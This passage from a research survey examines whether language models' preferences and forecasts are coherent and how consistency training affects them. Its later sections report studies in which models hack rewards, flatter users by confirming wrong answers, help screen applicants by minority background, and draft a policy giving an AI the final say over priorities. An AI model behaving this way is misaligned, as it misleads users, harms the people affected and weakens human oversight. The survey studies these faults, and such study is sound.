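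The models did worse when only the presentation changed. Moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change its score. Adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, a milder version of what happened to the diner when steak was available. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preference is fairly stable but its strength is not, so these effects change the choice only when two options are close. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made the effects larger.

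### The case that coherence grows with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that coherence can arise without anyone requiring it. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. They presented the options in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times.

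More capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, made more decisive choices and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of such groups, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are cyclic.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as uncertain, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and predicts that:

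P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted held-out answers more accurately for larger models. Larger models also valued lotteries more nearly at their expected utility, even when they had to work out the probabilities for themselves. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above what a random choice among many paintings would give, but it leaves a lot of answers that the utilities don't explain.

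The researchers checked two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for robustness. The models' utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options or put long software logs before the question. This result can be consistent with the evidence that presentation matters, because a high correlation between two lists of utilities shows only that the overall ranking is similar. Many close comparisons could still go the other way.

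Some models' answers depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. They support this by showing that counting such answers as ties makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

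The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues fits a preferential gap as well as it fits indifference. The small-improvement test could distinguish the two, for example by offering $3,050 instead of $3,000, but the amounts in the printed example are too far apart for that. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but their questions require a choice, so decisive answers don't rule out gaps either.

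### The challenge from graded outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that some utility function will always fit a fixed set of choices. It argues that the real test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. One ladder might describe the same recession at seven levels of severity. People checked the ladders and revised 35 of them. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each ladder was in the right order and kept 100 of the 146. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements from other topics, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0.

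Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that never fall as the outcome improves. It averaged 59.5% across all 16 model configurations. The table shows the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
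| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored about as well without reasoning as GPT-5.4 did with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply follow from scale, and that reasoning matters more. Reasoning helped in five of the six pairs, which agrees with *Sparks of Rationality*, though it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent.

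Failure to understand the ladders doesn't explain the low scores. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A version's position on its ladder also helped predict held-out choices. The models' preferences generally followed the ladder's order, but with local mistakes.

Under strict monotonicity, a single small dip anywhere in the curve counts as a failure. If dips were equally likely and independent at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps. But a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the ladder and always made the same choice would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates changed little from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share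 of any model. A flat curve can be sensible if the comparison statement is much better or worse than every version, but it isn't strong evidence of coherence.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did better on some topics than others. Without reasoning, models averaged 68% on life and species and 38% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models do worse where their training data contains more disagreement about values. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and only one about religion.

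### Whether coherence arises without being required

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different conditions. Suppose a model prefers version 5 of an outcome to version 4. If version 4 beats some other statement 60% of the time and version 5 beats it only 40% of the time, the model's majority preferences form a cycle. If the win rate instead falls from 90% to 80%, they don't, because both versions still usually win. Ajayi and colleagues count both drops as failures, while a test for cycles detects only the first.

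The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues use allows such dips. Suppose a comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 1. Version 4 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, and version 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.25. Version 5 has the higher mean, but the formula gives it a 75% chance of beating the statement, compared with 84% for version 4. A model could therefore fit the 2025 account exactly and still fail the 2026 test. Ajayi and colleagues also describe some complete reversals, so such dips can't explain all of the failures.

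The two studies also compare different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues tested models ranging from ones with half a billion parameters to leading models of 2024. Ajayi and colleagues started at 3 billion parameters, and their main evidence about scale comes from three versions of GPT-5.4. Coherence may improve quickly as very weak models get stronger, and then depend more on how developers train the models. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this increases coherence. If so, comparing model sizes within a family is weak evidence about the effect of scale alone.

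It is also unclear how much of this coherence arose without being required. Developers usually train chat models with rewards, and a reward model puts every reply on a single scale. That could teach a model to rank things consistently, even though nobody checks its preferences for cycles. One way to test this is to compare a chat model with the same model before this training. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had only had the initial training on text, and 10.1% of its curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the chat version without reasoning. But they calculated its win rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail. On a measure that tolerates small dips, its curves fitted a steady rise or fall better than those of nearly every other model.

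Forecasting is a clearer case. Andrews cites two studies that found incoherent probabilities in language models, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) and Paleka and colleagues (2025). The second found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length. Chandak and colleagues (2025) then trained models by rewarding accurate forecasts. The models' forecasts also became more consistent on Paleka's tests, although the training didn't reward consistency. Incoherent probabilities can't all be accurate, so training for accuracy puts some pressure on a model to remove them. A model's preference between a kayak and a national carbon tax is under no similar pressure, because no outcome ever shows that its answer was wrong.

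Models have thus acquired a good deal of coherence that nobody wrote into them. The 2026 results don't overturn that finding, but they do undermine the stronger claim that scale will remove the remaining violations. Ordinary training may be enough if a system only needs to avoid obvious cycles and plainly worse options. A designer can't assume it is enough if the system's choices must stay the same when the order of the options changes, particularly when the options are close in value.

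## Training a system towards coherence

Ordinary training mostly scores a language model's answers one at a time. A model may praise a business plan when its user seems proud of it and criticise the same plan when the user seems doubtful. Each reply can look reasonable alone, so scoring them separately won't reveal the inconsistency. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for consistency training, in which developers score answers to related questions together and reward the model when those answers fit together.

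### Scoring answers together

A consistency function φ takes a group of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the model's answers y₁, …, yₙ, and returns a higher number the better the answers fit together. In the simplest version, the designer chooses a relation R between inputs and a relation S between answers, and requires S whenever R holds:

φ = 0 if R fails or S holds, and φ = −1 otherwise.

For the business plan, R holds between two prompts that contain the same plan but reveal different opinions of it, and S holds between two assessments that have the same meaning. For transitivity, the inputs are three questions (A or B, B or C, A or C), and φ is −1 if the answers form a cycle. For probabilities, φ could be the negative of the profit a bettor can guarantee. A consistency function can also require answers to differ. Pres and colleagues describe one that penalises a model for applying one group's principles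 to users from another group when the two groups' principles conflict.

Most of these functions don't require anyone to know the right answers. Pres and colleagues argue that comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so another language model can often do the comparison. But the designer still has to state the relation correctly. One of their examples requires a model to give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" can't both be true, but both are false. If the rule covers such pairs, it penalises a model for correctly rejecting both.

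Training tries to raise E[φ], the average of φ when the model answers each input separately. This rewards certainty as well as agreement. Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time to both a question and its paraphrase. It treats the two identically, but its answers agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so E[φ] is −0.42. To reach 0, it has to give the same answer every time. Consistency training could therefore remove the random choice between run lengths that Thornley wants to train. To keep it, developers would have to compare the model's probabilities instead of its individual answers, or leave those questions out of the training.

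### A constraint, a penalty or a projection

Let J(θ) be the ordinary training score of a model with parameters θ, where higher is better. A hard constraint allows only models that are always consistent:

maximise J(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0.

Since φ is never positive, its average is 0 only if violations have probability zero. Requiring an average of 0 therefore imposes a fixed requirement on every group of inputs in the average. But language models learn through many small adjustments, and a pass-or-fail condition doesn't indicate which adjustment would help. In practice, developers enforce hard constraints when the model answers, by generating several answers and discarding those that violate φ. The guarantee then applies to the model and filter together, and covers only the answers that the filter checks as a group. If a user asks about A and B today and about B and C next week, the filter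 can check the two answers together only if it has kept the first.

Filtering also takes extra computation. A model that answered at random would need 4/3 attempts on average to rank three options without a cycle. Ten options require 45 comparisons, and only about one in 9.7 million sets of random answers would be free of cycles. Real models are far more consistent, but larger groups of options still give them more chances to produce a cycle.

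A system can correct inconsistent answers instead of discarding them. Paleka and colleagues tried this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), the source of the forecasting tests mentioned earlier. Their ArbitrageForecaster collects an existing forecaster's answers to related questions and adjusts them to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. This improved consistency on the kind of check used for the correction, most for pairs such as rain and no rain, and repeating the correction improved it further. But it didn't guarantee consistency even on that check, and it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or forecast accuracy.

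A penalty allows violations but makes them costly:

maximise J(θ) + λE[φ].

The number λ sets how heavily violations are penalised in training. Suppose a change to the model would lower its ordinary score by 0.03 and reduce violations from 20% of groups to 10%. The change improves the training objective only if 0.1λ is greater than 0.03, which means λ must be above 0.3. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular violation will disappear. A contradiction that occurs in one group in a million adds only λ/1,000,000 to the penalty, however serious it is. Any improvement is an average over the training inputs and may not extend to others. The model can also lose ordinary performance, especially on tasks where its answer ought to depend on context.

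The third method is posterior regularization, which pulls the model towards the nearest consistent distribution:

maximise J(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p_θ).

Here p_θ is the model's probability distribution over groups of answers, and Q contains every distribution that gives zero probability to groups that violate φ. The distance is KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y)), which is 0 only when q and p are the same. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but the objective is being maximised, so the distance has to be subtracted.) Removing every inconsistent group of answers from p_θ and rescaling the rest gives the nearest consistent distribution. The distance between that distribution and the model is −log of the probability that the model's answers are consistent.

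Suppose a model answers yes 80% of the time to a question and 60% of the time to its paraphrase. If the answers are independent, it says yes to both 48% of the time and no to both 8% of the time, so its answers agree 56% of the time. If we remove the disagreements, 0.48/0.56 = 86% of the remaining pairs are yes to both and 14% are no to both. Developers usually approximate this filtering by generating answers, keeping the consistent groups and fine-tuning the model on them once. But the model still answers each question separately, so if it now says yes 86% of the time to each, its answers agree only 76% of the time. A second round would raise the rate of yes answers to 97%, and a third to 99.9%.

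The nearest consistent distribution satisfies the requirement exactly, but the trained model only approximates it, and only on inputs like those used in training. Training also turns the model's leaning towards yes into near certainty, without any new evidence. If the right answer was no, training has entrenched the mistake. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made a model more likely to agree with its users' opinions.

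### Why consistency alone is too easy

If a model is trained only with a penalty for inconsistency, and no ordinary score, it can satisfy many consistency functions by giving the same reply to everything or by refusing every request. Adding checks rules out some of these solutions. For example, a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes a check that its probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. But it fails a check that its probabilities of rain with wind and rain without wind add up to its probability of rain, because the first two sum to 1 and the third is 0.5.

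But more checks won't catch a forecaster that is certain every day will be dry and calm, because its probabilities are coherent. The preferences of a model that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet are coherent too. Something other than coherence has to tie the answers to the facts or to what users want, which is why all three formulas include J. Pres and colleagues suggest either training for consistency and helpfulness together, or training for consistency at the end while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

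### Fixing the form and learning the rest

Designers can avoid the need for a penalty by restricting what a model can express. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* does this for people's choices between pairs of patients who need a kidney. Let H(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses patient x over patient y. The paper's three prescriptive axioms are:

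- Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order of the patients doesn't matter.
- Weak transitivity: H(x, z) is a continuous function of H(x, y) and H(y, z).
- Codomain span: for any patient x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some y for which H(x, y) has that value.

The paper proves that these axioms imply a score h for each patient and an increasing, S-shaped function σ such that:

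H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)).

Another axiom requires that the effects of changing different features don't interact, so the score is a sum with one term per feature, h(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d). The axioms don't determine the functions hᵢ, so the researchers learn them from each person's choices, assuming only that each function never changes direction. One version uses the Bradley–Terry formula for σ. If a person chooses Ana over Ben 73% of the time and Ben over Caro 73% of the time, this version must predict that she chooses Ana over Caro 88% of the time.

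Together, the three axioms require a single scale of value, although the paper describes them as weaker than the classical ones and weak transitivity alone doesn't require such a scale. The person chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when h(x) is greater than h(y), so her usual choices can't form a cycle. The axioms therefore ensure that any ranking the model learns from the data is coherent across every patient it can describe, including those nobody asked about. If a person's usual choices do form a cycle, the model of that person will be inaccurate.

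The extra freedom in hᵢ barely improved prediction. In studies of 15 and 40 people, the best version predicted 90% of held-out choices in both, while logistic regression, which makes each hᵢ a straight line, predicted 90% and 89%. The gap was larger, 89% against 85%, for five simulated decision-makers programmed to use rules of thumb. The learned functions are more useful for describing how people decide. For one participant, the difference between no dependants and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two, and the years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. A looser version of the last axiom allows this kind of interaction between factors.

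### When the stated rule can change

A model can also contradict its own account of how it behaves. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model so that the two agree. One prompt asks the model how it handles a type of request, and a separate prompt makes a request of that type. The function φ measures how well the stated rule fits the reply. Training minimises:

λ·L_behaviour + (1 − λ)·L_explanation.

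Both losses fall as agreement between the replies and the stated rules rises, but the first changes only the replies and the second only the stated rules. The designers require agreement, and their choice of λ determines how training produces it. With λ = 1, training changes the model's behaviour to fit its rules, with λ = 0 it changes the rules to fit the behaviour, and with λ = 0.5 it changes both.

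They first tested this on coin flips, where agreement is easy to measure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to produce flips for 100 named coins with different biases. For 50 coins, the model also learned to state the probability of heads. For the other 50 it saw only flips. The researchers then trained its statements on 40 of those 50 coins, with λ = 0. If the model produced h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earned:

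φ = (h·log p + t·log(1 − p)) / (h + t).

With 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The researchers measured how well the statements matched the flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match only as good as stating the average bias for every coin. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins. For the ten coins they had left out, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins (0.62). Ten coins is a small sample, but the model had evidently done more than memorise a separate number for each of the 40 coins.

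The second experiment used 756 requests that test how a model applies safety principles. Eight judges scored whether each reply followed the model's stated rule. All eight were the same language model, prompted to favour or reject different moral theories. To check the results independently, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new requests that the tested model would refuse if it followed its stated rule. Gemini also predicted the tested model's replies to another set of requests, with and without seeing the rule. The gain in the table is the improvement in accuracy from seeing the rule, divided by the largest improvement possible.

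| What training changed | Refused when its rule implied refusal | Gain from seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −0.09 |
| Stated rules | 92% | 0.81 |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 |

Changing the rules made the model much easier to predict, while changing its behaviour made it safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, behaviour training cut failures from 15% to 0.5%, and changing both the rules and the behaviour cut them to 3.5%. But behaviour training also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 1% to 10%. A comparison model, rewarded for its replies without reference to any stated rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the refusal test in the table, so the rules may have added little to that result.

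In one example, a user asks the model to read university applications and point out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with "traditional values". The original model stated a rule against content that promotes discrimination but offered to help anyway. After behaviour training, it refuses. After explanation training, it still helps, and its stated rule now excludes only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. Both outcomes count as fully consistent. Explanation training makes the model more candid about its behaviour by lowering its stated standard, which helps an auditor but doesn't help the applicants.

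Some of the new rules hardly constrain anything. For requests about human control over AI, one rule prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems. The model then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over priorities. All eight judges accepted the reply as consistent, although they were instructed to reject irrelevant rules. The test with Gemini is therefore better evidence than the judges' scores.

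Trivial solutions were a problem here too, with early versions drifting towards the rule "be safe" for every type of request. Pres and colleagues responded by asking the model for concrete criteria, rewarding it for not refusing needlessly and mixing in ordinary training data. These measures didn't solve the problem for Qwen3-8B, another small model, because it complied with nearly everything. Training, like testing, needs cases in which the system might fail, but Qwen3-8B's replies rarely tested what its rules implied about refusal, so the judges had almost nothing to correct.

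### Coherence from training on outcomes

Coherence can also improve when developers train for something else. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

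Rewarding accuracy discourages large contradictions much more than small ones. If the forecaster that assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain changed these to 0.55 and 0.45, its total squared error would fall by 0.005 whether or not it rained. If the two probabilities had added up to 1.01 instead of 1.1, correcting them in the same way would have reduced the error by only 0.00005.

The trained model improved on the consistency tests by Paleka and colleagues, by 44% on metrics based on a trader's profit and by 19% on metrics that allow for random error. The tests used yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028, whereas most training questions were open-ended. These overall figures don't show whether every kind of consistency improved.

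Training on outcomes also has trivial solutions. When Chandak and colleagues left out the extra 1 for a right answer, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, which guarantees a score near zero. With the extra 1, this fell to about 4%. Still, training for accuracy seems more likely to improve coherence than training for coherence is to improve accuracy. Training for accuracy made this model more consistent, whereas the ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent without becoming reliably more accurate.

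### Coherence in the limit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical model of a reasoner that becomes coherent over time. It starts from a problem with the standard axioms of probability, which require a reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it knows, including those nobody has worked out. Under these axioms, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement logically implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

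Avoiding every Dutch book is equally demanding, because a bettor who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can profit from it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bettors' computing time. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability as the price at which anyone may buy or sell. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits over time while limiting its possible losses. A strategy is polynomial-time if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of trading days.

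This is enough to remove lasting inconsistencies. Suppose the reasoner's prices for a sentence and its negation add up to $1.10 every day. A simple trader that sells one share of each every day earns 10 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor can't allow that, so the gap has to shrink towards zero. Efficient traders can exploit many other patterns in the same way. For example, if a program can't output both 0 and 1, the reasoner learns to assign the two outputs probabilities that add up to at most about 1, often long before it could run the program.

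Garrabrant and colleagues also construct such a reasoner. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders into one large trader and sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit. Every trader that could exploit the reasoner is eventually included.

The criterion rules out unlimited profits but allows finite ones. A trader may exploit the reasoner a billion times, as long as the profits eventually stop growing. The reasoner therefore becomes fully coherent only in the limit, and the proven bounds on how quickly it approaches coherence are poor.

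No algorithm could remove this delay altogether. To be exactly coherent about arithmetic, a program would have to assign probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. That would separate all the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. This impossibility applies to languages rich enough to express arithmetic. It doesn't excuse a forecaster whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.1, because a short list of simple events is easy to check, although checking can become impractical when the list is long.

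Even in the limit, the designer can't have every attractive property. Ideally, a reasoner would become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more, and eventually all, of its instances. No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit, so the logical inductor lacks it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select the questions worth thinking about.

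Their result supports a version of the coherence argument. A reasoner that faces every efficient trader forever will lose its persistent, exploitable inconsistencies. But a language model faces a limited number of training questions, and few of its users look for contradictions to profit from.

### How the guarantees compare with a built-in axiom

An axiom built into a system's form holds from the first day, on inputs nobody anticipated, and whether or not anyone tries to exploit the system, but training a system to satisfy the axiom doesn't guarantee any of this.

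| Method | How fully the requirement holds | Where it holds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom built into the form | Exactly | Every input the form can represent | Behaviour the form can't express |
| Filter on answers | Exactly | Answers checked together | Extra attempts, or no answer |
| Weighted penalty | As far as the penalty makes it worthwhile | On average, on inputs like those in training | Some ordinary performance |
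| Projection | More closely with each round | Inputs like those in training | The model's uncertainty |
| Training on outcomes | Partly, with more pressure on large contradictions | Mainly questions whose answers become known | Control over which requirements improve |
| Logical induction | Exactly, but only in the limit | Every sentence of a formal language | Impractical amounts of computation |

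A built-in guarantee of coherence depends on how the system represents its inputs. A model that gives each option a score will have transitive preferences between options, but its choices can still depend on wording, because it may give different scores to two descriptions of the same option. Designers can build in a remedy only if they can specify which descriptions are equivalent. This is easy for reordered lists but hard for paraphrases, where they will usually have to rely on training.

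Sometimes a designer can add an exact guarantee to a model that is already trained. Suppose H(x, y) is the probability that a language model chooses x when x comes first. Asking the question in both orders and averaging the two probabilities of choosing x, (H(x, y) + 1 − H(y, x))/2, satisfies complementarity exactly but takes twice the computation. If the model always picks whichever option comes first, H(x, y) and H(y, x) are both 1 and the average is 0.5. Averaging removes the effect of order but not cycles, since the averaged probabilities can still favour A over B, B over C and C over A. To rule out cycles too, the designer would have to score each option separately, and the model could then no longer take the alternative into account.

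## Judging whether a requirement is worth having

Complying with a coherence requirement may not make a system better. Andrews, whose tests measure compliance, warns that even if a system satisfies every axiom of expected utility, its probabilities and utility function "could be terrible". To judge a requirement, a designer has to compare the system she gets by imposing it with the one she would get without it. In the notation of the two-policy example, imposing a set of axioms C is worthwhile if V(π_C) − k(C) is greater than the value of the policy that development would produce without C.

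The formula doesn't specify what V measures. It could be whether a requirement makes a system's predictions more accurate, whether it improves the system's conduct, whether people still accept it after seeing what it forbids, or whether it suits the problems the system faces. Researchers have gathered evidence on each standard, and a requirement can do well on one and badly on another.

### Accuracy

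Coherence could be a sign of accuracy, even though a coherent forecaster can be wrong about everything. It would then be useful for judging forecasts on questions whose answers nobody will know for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tests this idea on eight language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues measured the models' inconsistency on ten checks and compared it with their Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

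More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Error rates on the MMLU exam predicted the Brier score less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. However, the correlations varied a great deal among the ten checks. The table gives them for some of the checks, using the measure based on a trader's profit.

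| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

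The check on conditional probabilities may do best because it is hard to pass without some understanding of how the two events are related. A forecaster can pass the check on A and not A just by subtracting the probability of A from 1. But the study compared few forecasters, so some of the differences between checks could be due to chance.

These correlations don't show that imposing consistency would make a forecaster more accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both. The ArbitrageForecaster's corrections didn't reliably improve accuracy. For example, correcting 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45 makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it makes the rain forecast less accurate if it rains.

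| Weather | Squared error on "rain" | Squared error on "no rain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.16 → 0.2025 | 0.25 → 0.2025 | 0.41 → 0.405 |
| No rain | 0.36 → 0.3025 | 0.25 → 0.3025 | 0.61 → 0.605 |

The correction lowers the total error whether or not it rains, but a user who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast if it does rain. For her question, the correction lowers the expected error only if the true probability of rain is below 0.575. The corrected forecaster in the experiment also returned an answer only to the original question, so its score could easily fail to reflect an improvement across the whole group of questions.

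Assuming that other people meet a coherence requirement can also improve predictions of their choices. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, on simulated consumers whose purchases all satisfied GARP. They then tested it on 154 real people who had each divided 50 budgets among three assets. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the later prices, and had it predict the later choices. The training reduced the average distance between predicted and actual purchases by 31% for the next choice (from 20.5 to 14.1) and by 17% for the next ten (from 16.8 to 13.9).

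Assuming that people satisfy GARP improved predictions even though only 20 of the 154 people did. Over ten choices, predictions got better for 121 people and worse for 33. People who came closer to satisfying GARP were easier to predict, but the correlation was only 0.46, and Aguiar and Kashaev advise against using closeness to GARP to decide whose choices to predict this way.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to coherence. The simulated consumers split their whole budget at random between the three goods, and the simulation discarded only purchases that would have violated GARP. Even without that filter, a consumer who spends a given share of her budget on a good buys half as much of it when its price doubles. A model trained on incoherent consumers could therefore also have learned that people spend their whole budget and buy less of a good when its price rises. Aguiar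 and Kashaev didn't train such a model, so these simpler patterns may explain some or most of the improvement.

### Effect on conduct

Developers of a system that acts may care more about what a requirement does to its behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models known faults and then measured whether consistency training made the faults more or less common. They made 108 faulty models from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

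- Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the listed tests.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour of many kinds that appears after training on one kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, in this experiment, is confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- Reliance on spurious correlations is using an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance, to guess the reviewer's rating.

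In five of the seven methods tested, the model produces its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or by revising a draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a misleading cue. One method trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity for both.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common, all methods | Change from matching answers | Change from matching internal activity |
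|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The five methods that use the model's own answers had smaller effects. Revising drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points. Choosing between answers generated in different ways reduced reward hacking the most, by 27.7 points according to one passage of the paper and 21.5 according to another.

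Earlier researchers had used the two matching methods to reduce sycophancy, which makes the rise here striking. Their models usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so training taught them to give the same honest answer when it did. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often showed the fault even without a cue, so training copied the fault instead. Training imposed the same requirement in both cases, that the two answers agree, but its effect depended on whether the copied answer was good.

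Africa and Mani also prove when choosing among a model's answers will amplify a fault. Suppose a model writes k answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which could be its confidence in the answer. If the probability of the fault never falls as the score rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a single random answer, and increasing k never makes the fault less likely. If the probability never rises with the score, the kept answer is at most as likely to have the fault as a single random answer, and increasing k never makes the fault more likely.

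For example, suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant, and that 40% of the confident answers and 20% of the hesitant ones are sycophantic. A single answer is sycophantic 30% of the time. If we sample three answers and keep a confident one whenever there is one, the kept answer is confident 7/8 of the time, so it is sycophantic 7/8·40% + 1/8·20% = 37.5% of the time. With eight answers, this rises to 39.9%. If the two rates were swapped, choosing among three answers would reduce sycophancy to 22.5%.

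In the experiments, though, η was nearly flat. Misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, which is too little to explain the large effects of training. On one model, two of the methods still reduced reward hacking by 17 and 22 points when the model wrote only one answer, so it had no others to choose from.

To look for other causes, Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or revision. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2. They conclude that training on self-generated answers suppresses the fragile faults, and that selecting or revising answers amplifies sycophancy. The evidence for the claim about sycophancy is weaker, because only one method differed significantly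 from the simpler training.

They suggest that sycophancy survives because it is more uniform than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while models hack rewards in many different ways. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If this is right, consistency training favours whatever a model already does most uniformly, whether or not it is good.

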